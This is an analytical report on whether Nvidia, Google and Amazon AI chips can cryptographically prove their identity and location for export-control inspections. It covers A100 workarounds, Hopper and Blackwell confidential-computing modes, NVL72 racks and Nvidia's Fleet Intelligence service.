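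This has become more awkward because Nvidia is making the service compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. Providers with A100s will have to account for them some other way.

### Substitutes for a key in the GPU

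Suppose Birch, the cloud company from the earlier example, owns a server with eight A100s, and an inspector wants to know whether they are still in it.

If the boards have a CEC1712, the inspector could ask for its firmware attestation. A valid report would show that a working security chip had approved the contents of the firmware memory beside it. The GPU would not have signed anything, so linking the report to the GPU depends on nobody having tampered with the board. The inspector also has to confirm that the chip is there. For the 80 GB plug-in card, the product brief gives two ways to check, using either the part number on the back or the nvidia-smi command. A remote inspector can use only the command, which runs on Birch's machine, where Birch can edit the output.

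The server may also have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard that can use its own key to sign a record of the software the host loaded at startup. If the inspector recognizes the operating system and the Nvidia driver in that record, he has some reason to trust their list of eight A100s. Birch could no longer cheat by editing a text file and would need a device that imitates an A100 well enough for the real driver to accept it. That is much harder, but the TPM can't rule it out, because it measures the host and not the GPU. The virtual machines in Microsoft's preview had a virtual TPM as well as GPU attestation, so Microsoft evidently didn't think the TPM was enough. An owner can also turn a TPM off, which leaves the inspector with no report. NVIDIA's *DGX Station A100 Firmware Known Issues* explains how to do this from the setup menu.

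Serial numbers help keep track of chips. If two data centers report the same number, at least one report is wrong, and if a number disappears from the reports, someone can look for the chip. But any computer can send a GPU's serial number, whether or not the GPU is there.

Even a GPU's model name can be changed. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that in November 2026 someone altered the fuses of an Nvidia mining card and turned it into a working A100 with 80 GB of memory. The card was from the Ampere generation, for which Nvidia lists countermeasures against fault injection. The hack required physical access, which every owner has. It changed what kind of GPU the card was, but there is no indication that it exposed a secret key or copied another card's identity.

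Physical inspection gives the best evidence about the GPUs themselves. An inspector who opens the server can count the boards, read the part numbers and run a test job. Nvidia already does something like this. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that the company sent field inspectors to customers in the region. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would continue to check products at customer sites after shipment. A visit shows only what was there that day, so Birch could sell the GPUs the following week, or borrow eight from another site before the inspector arrives. The inspector could make this harder by sealing the case and recording the TPM's public key. Later TPM reports would show that the same server was still running, but the inspector would have to return to check the seal.

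Inspecting old chips also takes a lot of work. A B200 provides about eight times as much compute as an A100, so inspectors would have to open servers for about eight times as many A100s to check the same amount of compute.

### How many are still running

Nvidia has probably sold about two million A100s and A800s, including a guess of one million sold before Epoch AI's data begin. Cloud companies don't publish how many they have switched off, so an estimate has to start from service life. Epoch AI assumes three to six years, which is too wide a range to help much. If every chip lasted six years, most would still be running, since most were sold after December 2020. If every chip lasted three, only those sold since December 2023 would be left, and by then Hopper had largely replaced the A100.

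Indirect evidence suggests that many of these chips are still installed. Lenovo has stopped selling the A100, but Nvidia still supports it. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* for its 2026 enterprise software includes the A100, the A800 and even the T4, but not the V100, which the earlier release 6.0 supported. Nvidia has also kept issuing firmware for the DGX A100, and *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 25.5.4* apparently dates from 2025. The company would have little reason to do this if customers had scrapped their machines.

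The resale market also suggests that A100s stay in use after their first owners finish with them. Tom's Hardware writes that used data-center GPUs are "everywhere" and values an 80 GB A100 at $20,000. That may be closer to the price of a new card than a used one, but people are paying $2,500 for a restricted mining card and then modifying it, so a real A100 is clearly worth more than scrap. Owners will usually sell the A100s they no longer need, so chips that leave the big clouds remain in the installed base. They become harder to inspect, however, because they move from a few large companies to many small buyers and the original sales records no longer show who has them.

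Perhaps 1 to 1.5 million A100s and A800s are still in use. They would supply 0.3 to 0.5 million H100e, or about 1 percent of the 40 million or more in the world. If every one ever sold were still running, the share would be about 1.5 percent. Even if Nvidia found a dormant key in all of them, the share of compute that can prove its identity would hardly change.

Volta chips matter even less to the total. Nvidia claims that an A100 performs up to 20 times as many operations per second as a Volta GPU when running finished models, according to Lenovo's guide. If that compares a V100 with the A100's highest 8-bit figure, 1,248 trillion operations per second, a V100 performs about 62 trillion, or 0.03 H100e. A million surviving V100s would then add less than 0.1 percent to the world total.

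## Nvidia's Hopper chips

Hopper, the generation after the A100's, was the first with a root of trust on the chip. The Hopper chips sold through late 2025 supply roughly 11 percent of the world's AI compute today, and Nvidia may have sold more since. Nvidia says each H100, the main Hopper chip, has its own fused identity key, so the uncertainty about the A100's key doesn't arise here. But Nvidia supports using the key only in two special modes, which are off by default and need a CPU with security features that some servers lack.

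### The key and its certificates

Nvidia burns a 384-bit private key into the fuses of each H100, according to its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacturing.

Much of what outsiders know about the rest of the design comes from Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They pieced it together from Nvidia's patents, its driver code and their own experiments on H100s. A verifier deals with a chain of five certificates:

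- The root certificate belongs to Nvidia, which signs it itself.
- The model certificate covers the type of chip.
- The provisioner certificate belongs to the authority that enrolls chips.
- The device identity certificate covers one individual GPU.
- The attestation certificate covers the key that signs reports.

The fused key signs only the last certificate, and a separate attestation key signs the reports. Each time the chip fully resets, boot code in read-only memory loads the first piece of changeable firmware, measures it along with certain security fuses, and derives the attestation key from the measurements. A given chip therefore gets the same attestation key at every reset unless that firmware changes.

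Three small processors on the H100 then start in order, each checking the next. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and communicates with Nvidia's driver. The GSP then starts SEC2, the security processor that also appeared in the A100 preview. Measurements go into a bank of 64 registers that firmware can extend but can't overwrite.

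Some boards also have an external security chip, a relative of the A100's CEC1712. In the Nvidia forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a reply explains that this chip checks and loads the FSP's firmware but doesn't sign the report. An H100 without it loses one check on its firmware but keeps its identity. (Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor does sign. Nvidia's patents name SEC2 and an Nvidia talk names the FSP, but a verifier sees the same report in either case.)

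### One H100 from reset to result

Suppose Birch, the cloud company from the earlier examples, rents one H100 to a customer called Cedar. Cedar wants to check the GPU before sending it a valuable model.

Birch first switches on confidential-computing (CC) mode, using an administrator's tool to set a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and then resets the GPU to apply the change. During the reset, a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it. The firmware then sets up a firewall between the GPU and the host machine, which CC mode treats as hostile. Gu and colleagues tested this firewall by reading all 4.2 million fields in the window through which a host normally controls an H100. About 8 percent of the fields returned a nonzero value with CC mode off, compared with only 1,042 fields with it on.

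Next, Birch starts a confidential virtual machine for Cedar. The CPU isolates and encrypts this machine's memory so that Birch can't read it. Nvidia's driver loads inside the machine and opens a session with the GSP, using an industry standard called SPDM that lets devices authenticate each other and agree on keys. The driver and the GSP perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties arrive at a shared secret without sending it, and derive 44 keys from the result. The CPU blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's memory directly, so data has to pass through a shared buffer that Birch can see. Each side uses the keys to encrypt what it puts there.

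Cedar's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and passes it to the GPU through the driver. The GPU returns a signed report containing the number, 64 measurement records, and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions.

To check the signature, the verifier collects the GPU's own two certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a tampered driver could supply a fake root and a matching fake chain. It also queries an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

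The verifier checks the measurements last. It downloads two signed files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware) and one for the driver, and compares them with the report. The files are separate because Nvidia releases the VBIOS and the driver on different schedules. The measurements don't cover everything in the GPU, because hashing every register and all the memory would be impractical. Nvidia instead chose registers that show whether the firmware has set up CC mode properly.

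If the values match, Cedar's software sets a "ready" flag and the driver starts accepting work. Cedar could set the flag by hand without checking anything, so the flag is no evidence to anyone else that Cedar checked. When Cedar finishes, Birch resets the GPU again, which erases its memory and the session keys.

Cedar can run the checks inside its own virtual machine with Nvidia's open-source local verifier, or send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the result and an expiry time. Nertney writes that the service stores each random number for 24 hours and will not process it twice for the same GPU. But each server instance keeps its own record, so another instance might accept the repeat. An outside inspector should therefore choose the number himself and not accept a token based on one that Birch chose.

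Using the local verifier still requires trusting Nvidia. The verifier gets reference values and revocation status from Nvidia's servers, or from saved copies that may be out of date.

A successful GPU check doesn't cover the CPU either. In the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a user's GPU passed attestation but the CPU failed because a device file the software needed was missing. The reply says that Nvidia doesn't directly support CPU attestation. Cedar needs both checks because its secrets pass through the CPU before they reach the GPU. An inspector who only wants to know whether the H100 is genuine can get most of the evidence from the GPU's report.

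Researchers have found weaknesses in deployed confidential computing, including Nvidia's, so a chip's ability to attest doesn't guarantee that its reports are trustworthy.

### A capability that arrived by update

The first H100 buyers couldn't do any of this, because the chip reached the market in late 2022 and software support for confidential computing came only in July 2023 (Edgeless Systems, *Nvidia Hopper H100*). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) dates the software's general release to February 2024. Nvidia had added Protected PCIe, a second mode for servers with eight GPUs, by August 2025.

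| When | What became available | Firmware | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CC mode, early access | VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01 or later | R535.86 |
| February 2024 | CC mode, general release | not given | R550 or later |
| By August 2025 | Protected PCIe mode | 1.7.0 or later | R570 or later |

H100s from the first shipments needed new firmware and a new driver to support attestation, but no new silicon. Hopper is the clearest example of attestation being enabled in chips already sold. This was possible because Nvidia had put the key, the certificate and the measuring circuits in place before the chips left the factory. The confidential-computing hardware nearly missed the H100, because Nvidia's engineers asked for it late in the chip's development.

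CC mode also needs a CPU that can create a trusted execution environment, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, so the update wasn't enough for servers without one. When NVIDIA announced the general release, it listed AMD's Milan and Genoa server chips and Intel's Emerald Rapids. It later added Intel's Granite Rapids for Protected PCIe.

Sapphire Rapids, the Intel generation before Emerald Rapids, is on neither list. In 2023 Nvidia wrote that TDX on those chips was in early access, for select customers only. Sapphire Rapids was Intel's newest server chip when the H100 was new, so many H100s are probably in servers with CPUs that Nvidia doesn't support for attestation. To attest them, their owners would have to change the CPUs or move the GPUs to other servers. Nvidia doesn't publish how many Hoppers this affects.

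### Why operators leave the modes off

CC mode gives each virtual machine a single GPU, which can't exchange data directly with other GPUs. That is enough to run a small model but not to train a large one, which needs many GPUs working together.

Nvidia originally planned to encrypt traffic between GPUs. Nertney's 2023 paper describes H100s in CC mode sending each other encrypted data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Instead, Nvidia eventually released Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. Protected PCIe still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but Nvidia removed the encryption between GPUs to improve performance.

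Protected PCIe weakens secrecy, because someone who taps the links inside the server could read the data. This matters much less for identity, because each GPU still signs its own report. The check also covers the switches, so Protected PCIe gives an inspector slightly more information than CC mode does.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes limit Protected PCIe to air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four switches (NVIDIA, 2025).

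The modes also slow some work down. Nvidia measured about 4 gigabytes a second for encrypted transfers between the CPU and an H100, over a connection that can normally carry about 60. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, so a job that does a lot of computing on a little data slows down very little. The modes are a bigger problem for large training clusters, because neither supports GPUDirect RDMA. Clusters use this feature to connect thousands of GPUs in different servers, by letting network cards move data directly into and out of GPU memory.

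A company training on ten thousand H100s therefore has good reason to keep both modes off. It could still prove which GPUs it has if its servers have suitable CPUs. To do this, it would take each server out of service, reset the GPUs into Protected PCIe mode, answer the inspector's challenge, and reset them again. If this took an hour per server every month, the company would lose about 0.14 percent of its computing time.

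That is practical for a regular inventory. But the report describes a GPU that has just restarted in a special mode for the inspection, so it can't show what firmware the GPU was running the day before.

### With both modes off

The next question is whether a Hopper in ordinary operation could sign a report too. One owner had a practical reason to ask, because he wondered whether his cards were counterfeit. In the forum thread *GPU authenticity*, he describes buying a couple of second-hand H100 plug-in cards that gave the device number of the SXM5 version, which mounts on a server's GPU board instead of plugging into a slot. The cards also had warranty stickers that he didn't expect to see on new ones.

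The reply told him to put the GPU in CC mode, use an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, install a confidential virtual machine and run the attestation software. It offered no simpler way to use the key. It also warned that passing attestation would show only that the chip was real. Someone could desolder a chip from an SXM5 board and fit it to a plug-in card, and if the card worked at all, the attestation would still pass.

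Nvidia's instructions are consistent with the reply. For Hopper, NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists a confidential virtual machine as a prerequisite. The *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who can't retrieve a report or certificate chain to make sure CC mode is on. Fleet Intelligence can attest newer GPUs outside CC mode, but not Hopper GPUs.

Nvidia doesn't support attestation on a Hopper with both modes off, but the chip may still be capable of it, since what is known of the design suggests that the limitation is mostly in software. The identity key stays in the fuses whatever the mode, and Nertney says that the chip generates its attestation key at every full reset. The part known to depend on the mode is the connection to the driver, which sets up its SPDM session with the GSP when CC mode is on. Nvidia writes both the driver and the GSP's firmware, so it could presumably open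 a similar connection for attestation alone. It has done something somewhat similar before, when it used an update to give Hoppers Protected PCIe, a second mode in which they sign reports.

Host-side software also exists. NVIDIA's current attestation kit handles GPUs outside CC mode if they are "supported".

The best evidence against this view is that Nvidia hasn't done it, although it was looking at options for Hopper in December 2025. The chip may have a hardware limitation that Nvidia hasn't disclosed, such as a signing circuit that works only behind the firewall. Or Nvidia may have decided that the engineering work wasn't worthwhile for a generation it was about to stop selling.

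The second explanation seems more likely, but nobody has publicly demonstrated an H100 signing a report with both modes off. Until someone does, a Hopper chip in a server with an unsuitable CPU should be counted as having a key that is currently unusable. Its owner can make the key usable by changing the server, and Nvidia might be able to do so with an update.

### The H200, the China models and the GH200

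The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia treats the two alike. The August 2025 release notes list version 1.8.0 as the minimum firmware for CC mode on both, and Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists both for single-GPU use and for Protected PCIe.

The H800 and the H20, Nvidia's downgraded models for China, still support confidential computing. The release notes list the minimum firmware for CC mode as 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800 and 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20. The H800's version number is one step above the first H100 firmware that supported CC mode, which suggests the H800 gained support around the same time. A reply in the forum thread *Does H800 support HCC?* confirms that an owner can turn on CC mode in an H800 with Nvidia's usual tools.

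Support for Protected PCIe on the China models is less clear. The release notes describe it as a mode for Hopper GPUs in general, but the only firmware they list for it is the H100 and H200 version. *Supported Platforms* doesn't mention the China models, but it covers only one kind of confidential software, so the omission is weak evidence about what the chips can do.

At least one Chinese company, Alibaba Cloud, rents out confidential machines with one or eight Nvidia GPUs. Alibaba doesn't name the GPU model in its instructions, but the single-GPU machines work with driver 550.144.03, which is from the same series that brought CC mode to general release on the H100. The GPUs are very probably Hoppers.

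The chips that Nvidia designed for China can also prove their identity, at least in confidential computing mode. Whether their owners will let an American inspector request that proof is a political matter.

The GH200 combines a Hopper GPU with Grace, Nvidia's own Arm-based CPU, in a single module. Nertney wrote in a 2023 paper that an Arm CPU would need CCA, Arm's version of a trusted execution environment, to work with an H100 in CC mode. Grace uses a generation of Arm cores without CCA. By 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed only Intel and AMD CPUs in the requirements, and the August 2025 release notes don't list the GH200 for either mode.

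The GPU in a GH200 almost certainly contains a fused key, like any other Hopper. But the CPU is part of the same module, so an owner can't replace it. Unless Nvidia finds a way for Hoppers to attest without a confidential virtual machine, the key will stay unused for the life of the chip.

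## Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can sign an attestation report with CC mode off and no confidential virtual machine. Nvidia has sold more computing power in Blackwells than in all its earlier AI chips combined, so this change affects the worldwide share more than anything Nvidia did for Hopper. It matters most for the NVL72, the rack in which most Blackwells ship, because the rack's CPUs probably rule out confidential computing. Its GPUs can very likely still prove their identity.

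### Attestation with CC mode off

Nvidia's attestation software now has two sets of requirements. Confidential computing requires a supported GPU connected to a confidential virtual machine. What Nvidia calls general attestation requires only a supported GPU in a computer with an x86 (Intel or AMD) or Arm processor. The manual for Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, limits attestation support to Blackwell and newer chips in systems that are not in confidential computing (CC) mode.

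This makes inspection much more practical, because Birch no longer has to take servers out of service as it did for its H100s. With a B200, a small program collects the signed report while the server runs normally. Birch loses almost no computing time, so the inspector can request a report every day. The report also describes the GPU in the state in which Birch uses it.

Birch still controls the computer around the GPU, so it can block a report, but it can't forge one. An inspector who gets valid answers signed with 5,000 different keys knows that at least 5,000 genuine GPUs exist and that Birch can reach them all. He doesn't know whether they are in Birch's building, because a server there could forward his random number to a GPU in another country and send back the signed answer.

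With CC mode on, attestation of a single Blackwell GPU follows the same steps as on Hopper, and the same software works for both, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

Blackwell is the first Nvidia chip whose attestation the company supports in ordinary use. Hopper doesn't count under this definition, even though every Hopper chip has a key. Blackwell made up roughly two-fifths of the compute in Epoch AI's January 2026 table, and its share has probably risen since.

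Most of the evidence for this comes from Nvidia's documentation. Outside researchers have tested Hopper's design experimentally, and Blackwell's attestation outside CC mode should be tested the same way. But Nvidia sells the feature to large customers, who would notice if it didn't work.

### Encrypted links between GPUs

Blackwell also removes one of the drawbacks of CC mode. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

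In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode that puts up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, with encrypted links between them, but customers had to wait for it. In release notes from the same month, Nvidia allowed only one GPU per virtual machine and called the limit temporary. A user in the forum thread tried eight and found that NVLink didn't appear. The advice was to wait for a coming release, and a later post confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with full encryption on version 590 of the driver. Nvidia's white papers are evidently better evidence of what its chips can do than of which features customers can use at the time.

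Nvidia now offers the eight-GPU mode on its standard server boards, the HGX B200 and HGX B300. It measured the performance loss on a B300 server running Qwen 3.5, a large language model with 397 billion parameters. Across 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous requests, CC mode reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average of about 4 percent. The "98%" in the headline of Nvidia's post is therefore closer to the best case than to the typical one, but even the largest loss is modest for many customers.

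Those tests measured only inference. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, but CC mode supports at most eight. As of the August 2025 release notes, CC mode was also still incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which large training clusters depend on. Companies that train large models therefore have reason to leave CC mode off on Blackwell too, and anyone inspecting them will depend on the general kind of attestation.

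Data passing between the CPU and a Blackwell chip can still go through a shared buffer, as on Hopper, with software encrypting it. Blackwell also has circuits for a faster method that encrypts the connection itself, but this works only if the CPU and any switch in between support it too. Nertney and Mandakolathur presented it as a future feature.

Identity doesn't depend on any of this, but encrypted links may lead more owners to keep CC mode on all the time, which also gives them attestation.

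### What an NVL72 rack can protect

An NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's Arm-based CPUs. The GB200 and GB300 versions use Blackwell GPUs and Grace CPUs. Grace is also the CPU in the GH200, where it leaves the identity key unused.

Suppose Cedar, the customer from the earlier example, rents part of a GB200 rack from Birch. Nvidia's driver runs on a Grace CPU, where it sets up secret keys with the GPU, and Cedar's model passes through the Grace's memory on its way to the GPU. If the Grace can't hide that memory from the machine's administrator, Birch can copy the model or steal the keys. Perfect encryption inside the GPU wouldn't help, because Birch would read the data before the driver encrypted it.

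Nvidia's Grace CPU apparently doesn't support CCA, Arm's architecture for confidential computing. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia fixed Grace's design before Arm had fully ratified CCA because it considered reaching the market quickly more important than waiting. The reply most likely came from someone at Nvidia, since it gives the company's reasons for a design decision.

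Nvidia's other documents fit this account. Nertney and Mandakolathur's requirement for an Intel or AMD CPU applies to Blackwell as well as Hopper. In its 2026 post on performance, Nvidia names the HGX B200, the HGX B300 and a plug-in card, the RTX PRO 6000, but neither of the Grace racks. NVIDIA also lists only Intel and AMD processors for its confidential containers. (That list leaves out the B300 too, on which Nvidia has run confidential computing itself, so a system's absence from it proves little.)

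However, a reply in the thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* implies that the GB200 supports confidential computing. The DGX Spark is a small Nvidia desktop computer whose GB10 chip combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU. A user learned that it doesn't support confidential computing and asked whether the same was true of the GB200. The answer was "This is specific to the GB10".

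The server maker Supermicro advertises confidential computing for both the HGX B300 and the GB300 NVL72. Its *Secure AI* lists confidential virtual machines and containers among the features. In its guide to the Grace Blackwell module, Nvidia writes that Blackwell's confidential computing is nearly as fast as unencrypted operation and that customers can now secure even the largest models.

These sources don't explain how a Grace CPU would protect its memory. The sentence in Nvidia's guide is general marketing for Blackwell, and Supermicro may have attributed to the GB300 features that only the HGX B300 has. The forum answer is stronger evidence because it answers a question about the GB200 specifically, but it is one line long and may refer only to the GPU. Nvidia's repeated requirement for an Intel or AMD CPU is stronger evidence than any of these.

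A newer Nvidia product might give owners of Grace racks some protection without CCA. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes "Confidential Bare-Metal", which lets an AI company run its model directly on dedicated machines, without a virtual machine and without having to trust the company that provides them. The page doesn't name the hardware this works on, but it credits the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 with unlocking confidential computing at the scale of a rack, which suggests that the GB200 doesn't have it.

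On balance, GB200 and GB300 racks are best classed as unable to run confidential computing. That classification could change if Nvidia published a supported configuration that includes a Grace CPU.

### What the same rack can attest

General attestation doesn't need a protected CPU, so Grace's limitation matters much less for identity. Nvidia provides its attestation software and Fleet Intelligence agent for both Arm and x86 computers. It supports attestation on Blackwell and doesn't exclude Grace racks. Its instructions don't name the GB200 or GB300, but the GPUs in those systems can very probably sign reports in ordinary use.

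The GB200 and the GH200 both use a Grace CPU, which can't run a confidential virtual machine. The GB200's GPUs can still sign a report because Blackwell, unlike the GH200's Hopper, doesn't need a confidential virtual machine to do so.

Other parts of the rack can attest too. The switches that connect the GPUs sit in separate trays, and NVIDIA describes how to check a GB200 switch tray. Small security chips beside the main components hold private keys, and Nvidia issues certificates for them. These chips sign measurements of the firmware for:

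- the tray's management controller
- a programmable logic chip
- the tray's own CPU
- the NVLink switch chips

A TPM separately signs a record of the software that starts the switch's operating system.

To use this, an inspector needs a login from Birch. He sends a 256-bit random number to the management controller, which passes it to the right security chip and returns the signed result when it is ready. One of the two interfaces also lets him leave the number out, in which case the controller generates one, but he should always supply his own, as with a GPU.

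A valid set of answers shows that the switch tray is genuine and its firmware is approved. It gives no direct information about the GPUs or Grace CPUs, which are in other trays. An inspector might still find it useful to learn that a rack's switches respond while half its GPUs don't. NVIDIA has also added attestation to several network cards, including the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8.

### Rubin

Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, which succeed Grace. Nvidia describes the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them as a single security domain that protects models and data across the whole rack. This implies that Vera has the memory protection that Grace lacks. The domain includes nine times as many GPUs as a Blackwell customer can put in one confidential virtual machine.

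The HGX Rubin NVL8 is a smaller system, an eight-GPU board that buyers can pair with either Vera or x86 CPUs. The switch chip for the new generation of NVLink also supports attestation.

| System | GPU attestation with CC mode off | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | Not supported | Yes, with a suitable Intel or AMD CPU |
| GH200 | Not supported | Not documented |
| B200 and B300 servers | Yes | Yes, with a suitable Intel or AMD CPU |
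| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | Very probably | Probably not |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, according to Nvidia | Yes, across the rack, according to Nvidia |

The last row calls for some caution because customers waited a long time for Blackwell's eight-GPU mode. Nvidia also announces software support before it sells the hardware. For example, it named Vera Rubin as a supported platform when it released Fleet Intelligence in spring 2026, but it still hadn't booked any Rubin sales by the end of July.

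The number of Rubins Nvidia has shipped since then is uncertain, but they can't yet be a large part of the world's compute. At the recent growth rate, all chipmakers added about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of that, its usual share, it added 6 million. If Rubin made up a tenth of Nvidia's total, which would be a quick start, it added 0.6 million H100e, about 1.5 percent of the world's installed compute.

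An error in this guess would hardly change the number of chips that can attest in ordinary use, because a buyer who doesn't get a Rubin will usually get a Blackwell, which can also attest. It would matter more for rack-scale confidential computing. If Grace racks can't provide that, Rubin is the only Nvidia generation that can, and very little rack-scale confidential capacity is in use today.

### Fleet Intelligence

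A chip's ability to attest is of little use to an inspector unless somebody collects the reports. Nvidia's system for collecting them is Fleet Intelligence, which grew out of the location software that Reuters reported in December 2025. Lambda and IREN, which rent out GPUs, were among the customers who tried an early version. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, dates Nvidia's post about the service to May. By then Nvidia had made the service generally available for free.

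The service mostly does routine maintenance. The owner installs an agent on each server, and the agent streams data on temperature, power use, errors and idle GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the agent can't change any server settings. The company is also publishing the agent's source code, so owners can check what data it sends.

The identity check runs once a day, or whenever the owner asks for it. The agent collects a signed report from the GPU and sends it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The result appears on the owner's dashboard.

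Owners can also download a report that lists their GPUs and the status of each. An inspector shouldn't rely on a copy supplied by the owner, who could have edited it. It would be better to get the results from Nvidia, if the inspector is willing to trust the company to keep the records as well as make the chips.

It is less clear how the service determines a GPU's location. Nvidia promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location, but its post on the general release describes no location test. The post mentions only that owners can view their GPUs grouped by the site where they enrolled them. If that were the whole method, the service would be relying on the location Birch entered.

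The December 2025 reports suggest that Nvidia estimates location independently. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timed challenges can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. The challenges also can't show who is using the chip, so they don't detect a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet.

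The same article warns that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location, for example by having a server in the permitted place answer the timed message while the GPU signs its identity report from somewhere else. To prevent this, the GPU itself would have to sign the timed message. But every millisecond of signing could add up to 100 kilometers to the estimated distance, unless the verifier knew exactly how long signing takes.

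### From voluntary to required

For its first year, Fleet Intelligence was optional. Owners had to ask for access, install the agent and leave it running. A smuggler had no reason to do any of this, and neither did many honest owners, so a GPU's absence from the service wasn't suspicious.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out GPUs. These companies must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The requirement extends the earlier policy for partners in Southeast Asia. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's view that the new measures depart from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

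Some of Nvidia's partners have their own reasons to cooperate. Commerce Department rules issued in November require companies to get a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would certainly adopt the service if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. Its sales chief also worried that honest customers who had already passed background checks would face another compliance requirement.

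Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, didn't say which GPU generations the rule covers, and didn't explain what happens to a company that refuses. The rule apparently doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to firms that buy GPUs for their own use. It also gives Nvidia little power over someone who bought chips from a smuggler and doesn't expect to buy from Nvidia directly. It could still help find where smuggled chips came from, because a neocloud that sold its GPUs would have to explain why they had stopped reporting.

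Fleet Intelligence only monitors Hopper GPUs, so a neocloud with only H100s could install the agent on every server and still be unable to prove through the service that any of its GPUs are genuine.

This also affects the one coverage figure Nvidia has published. In the November announcement, Nvidia wrote that Fleet Intelligence "covers over 100,000 datacenter GPUs in the field", but not that all of them had passed attestation, and Martin describes them as monitored. At least one early customer had enrolled both generations, since Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the service's view of the company's "Blackwell/Hopper GPU fleet". The number of GPUs that attest is therefore probably lower than the published figure, and Nvidia hasn't released the split.

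The figure also can't include all of Nvidia's own machines, because the company runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its DGX Cloud service. Even if every covered GPU were a Blackwell that attests daily, 100,000 would be a small fraction of the roughly 3 million Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

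## Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google's TPUs and Amazon's AI chips supplied about 24 percent of the compute in the installed-base table, while surviving A100s supply about 1 percent of today's total. Misclassifying the Google and Amazon chips would distort the estimate far more than any discovery about old Nvidia cards. Google has published a lot about the security chip beside a TPU but much less about the TPU itself. Amazon lets customers verify the virtual machine that controls a Trainium chip, but this doesn't show whether the chip itself can sign anything.

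### An accelerator that changes hosts

An accelerator plugs into an ordinary computer, its host, and a security chip in the host can sign reports even if the accelerator can't. Such a report is weaker proof of the accelerator's identity than one signed by the accelerator itself. Suppose Birch, the cloud company from the earlier examples, installs eight of its own accelerators in each server. Each server's motherboard has a security chip with a certified key, but the accelerators have no keys.

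An inspector sends a random number to server 20. The server's security chip signs it together with measurements of the server's firmware, and everything matches. That night, Birch moves all eight accelerators to server 31, in a building unknown to the inspector. In the morning, the inspector sends server 20 a new random number. The server has started up with the same firmware, so its report is identical except for that number. Server 31 has its own security chip, which would sign a valid report about server 31 but has no record of where the accelerators came from.

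If each accelerator had its own key, the keys would move with the chips. Server 20 could then answer challenges to its original eight accelerators only by forwarding the challenges to server 31. Even then, the inspector would learn that Birch still had the chips. If Birch filled the empty slots with older accelerators, those accelerators would sign with different keys.

The difference also affects counting. Valid reports from 1,000 of Birch's servers prove that 1,000 security chips exist, but the number of accelerators could be anywhere from zero to 8,000. Keys inside the accelerators would give the inspector a minimum number of accelerators, as they do for Blackwells.

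Software can narrow the gap. If the host's report covers the operating system and the driver, their list of accelerators is some evidence of which ones are present, as with an A100 in a server with a TPM. Putting the security chip on the accelerator's own board also helps, because Birch then has to unsolder something to separate them. But only a key inside the accelerator shows directly that the accelerator took part.

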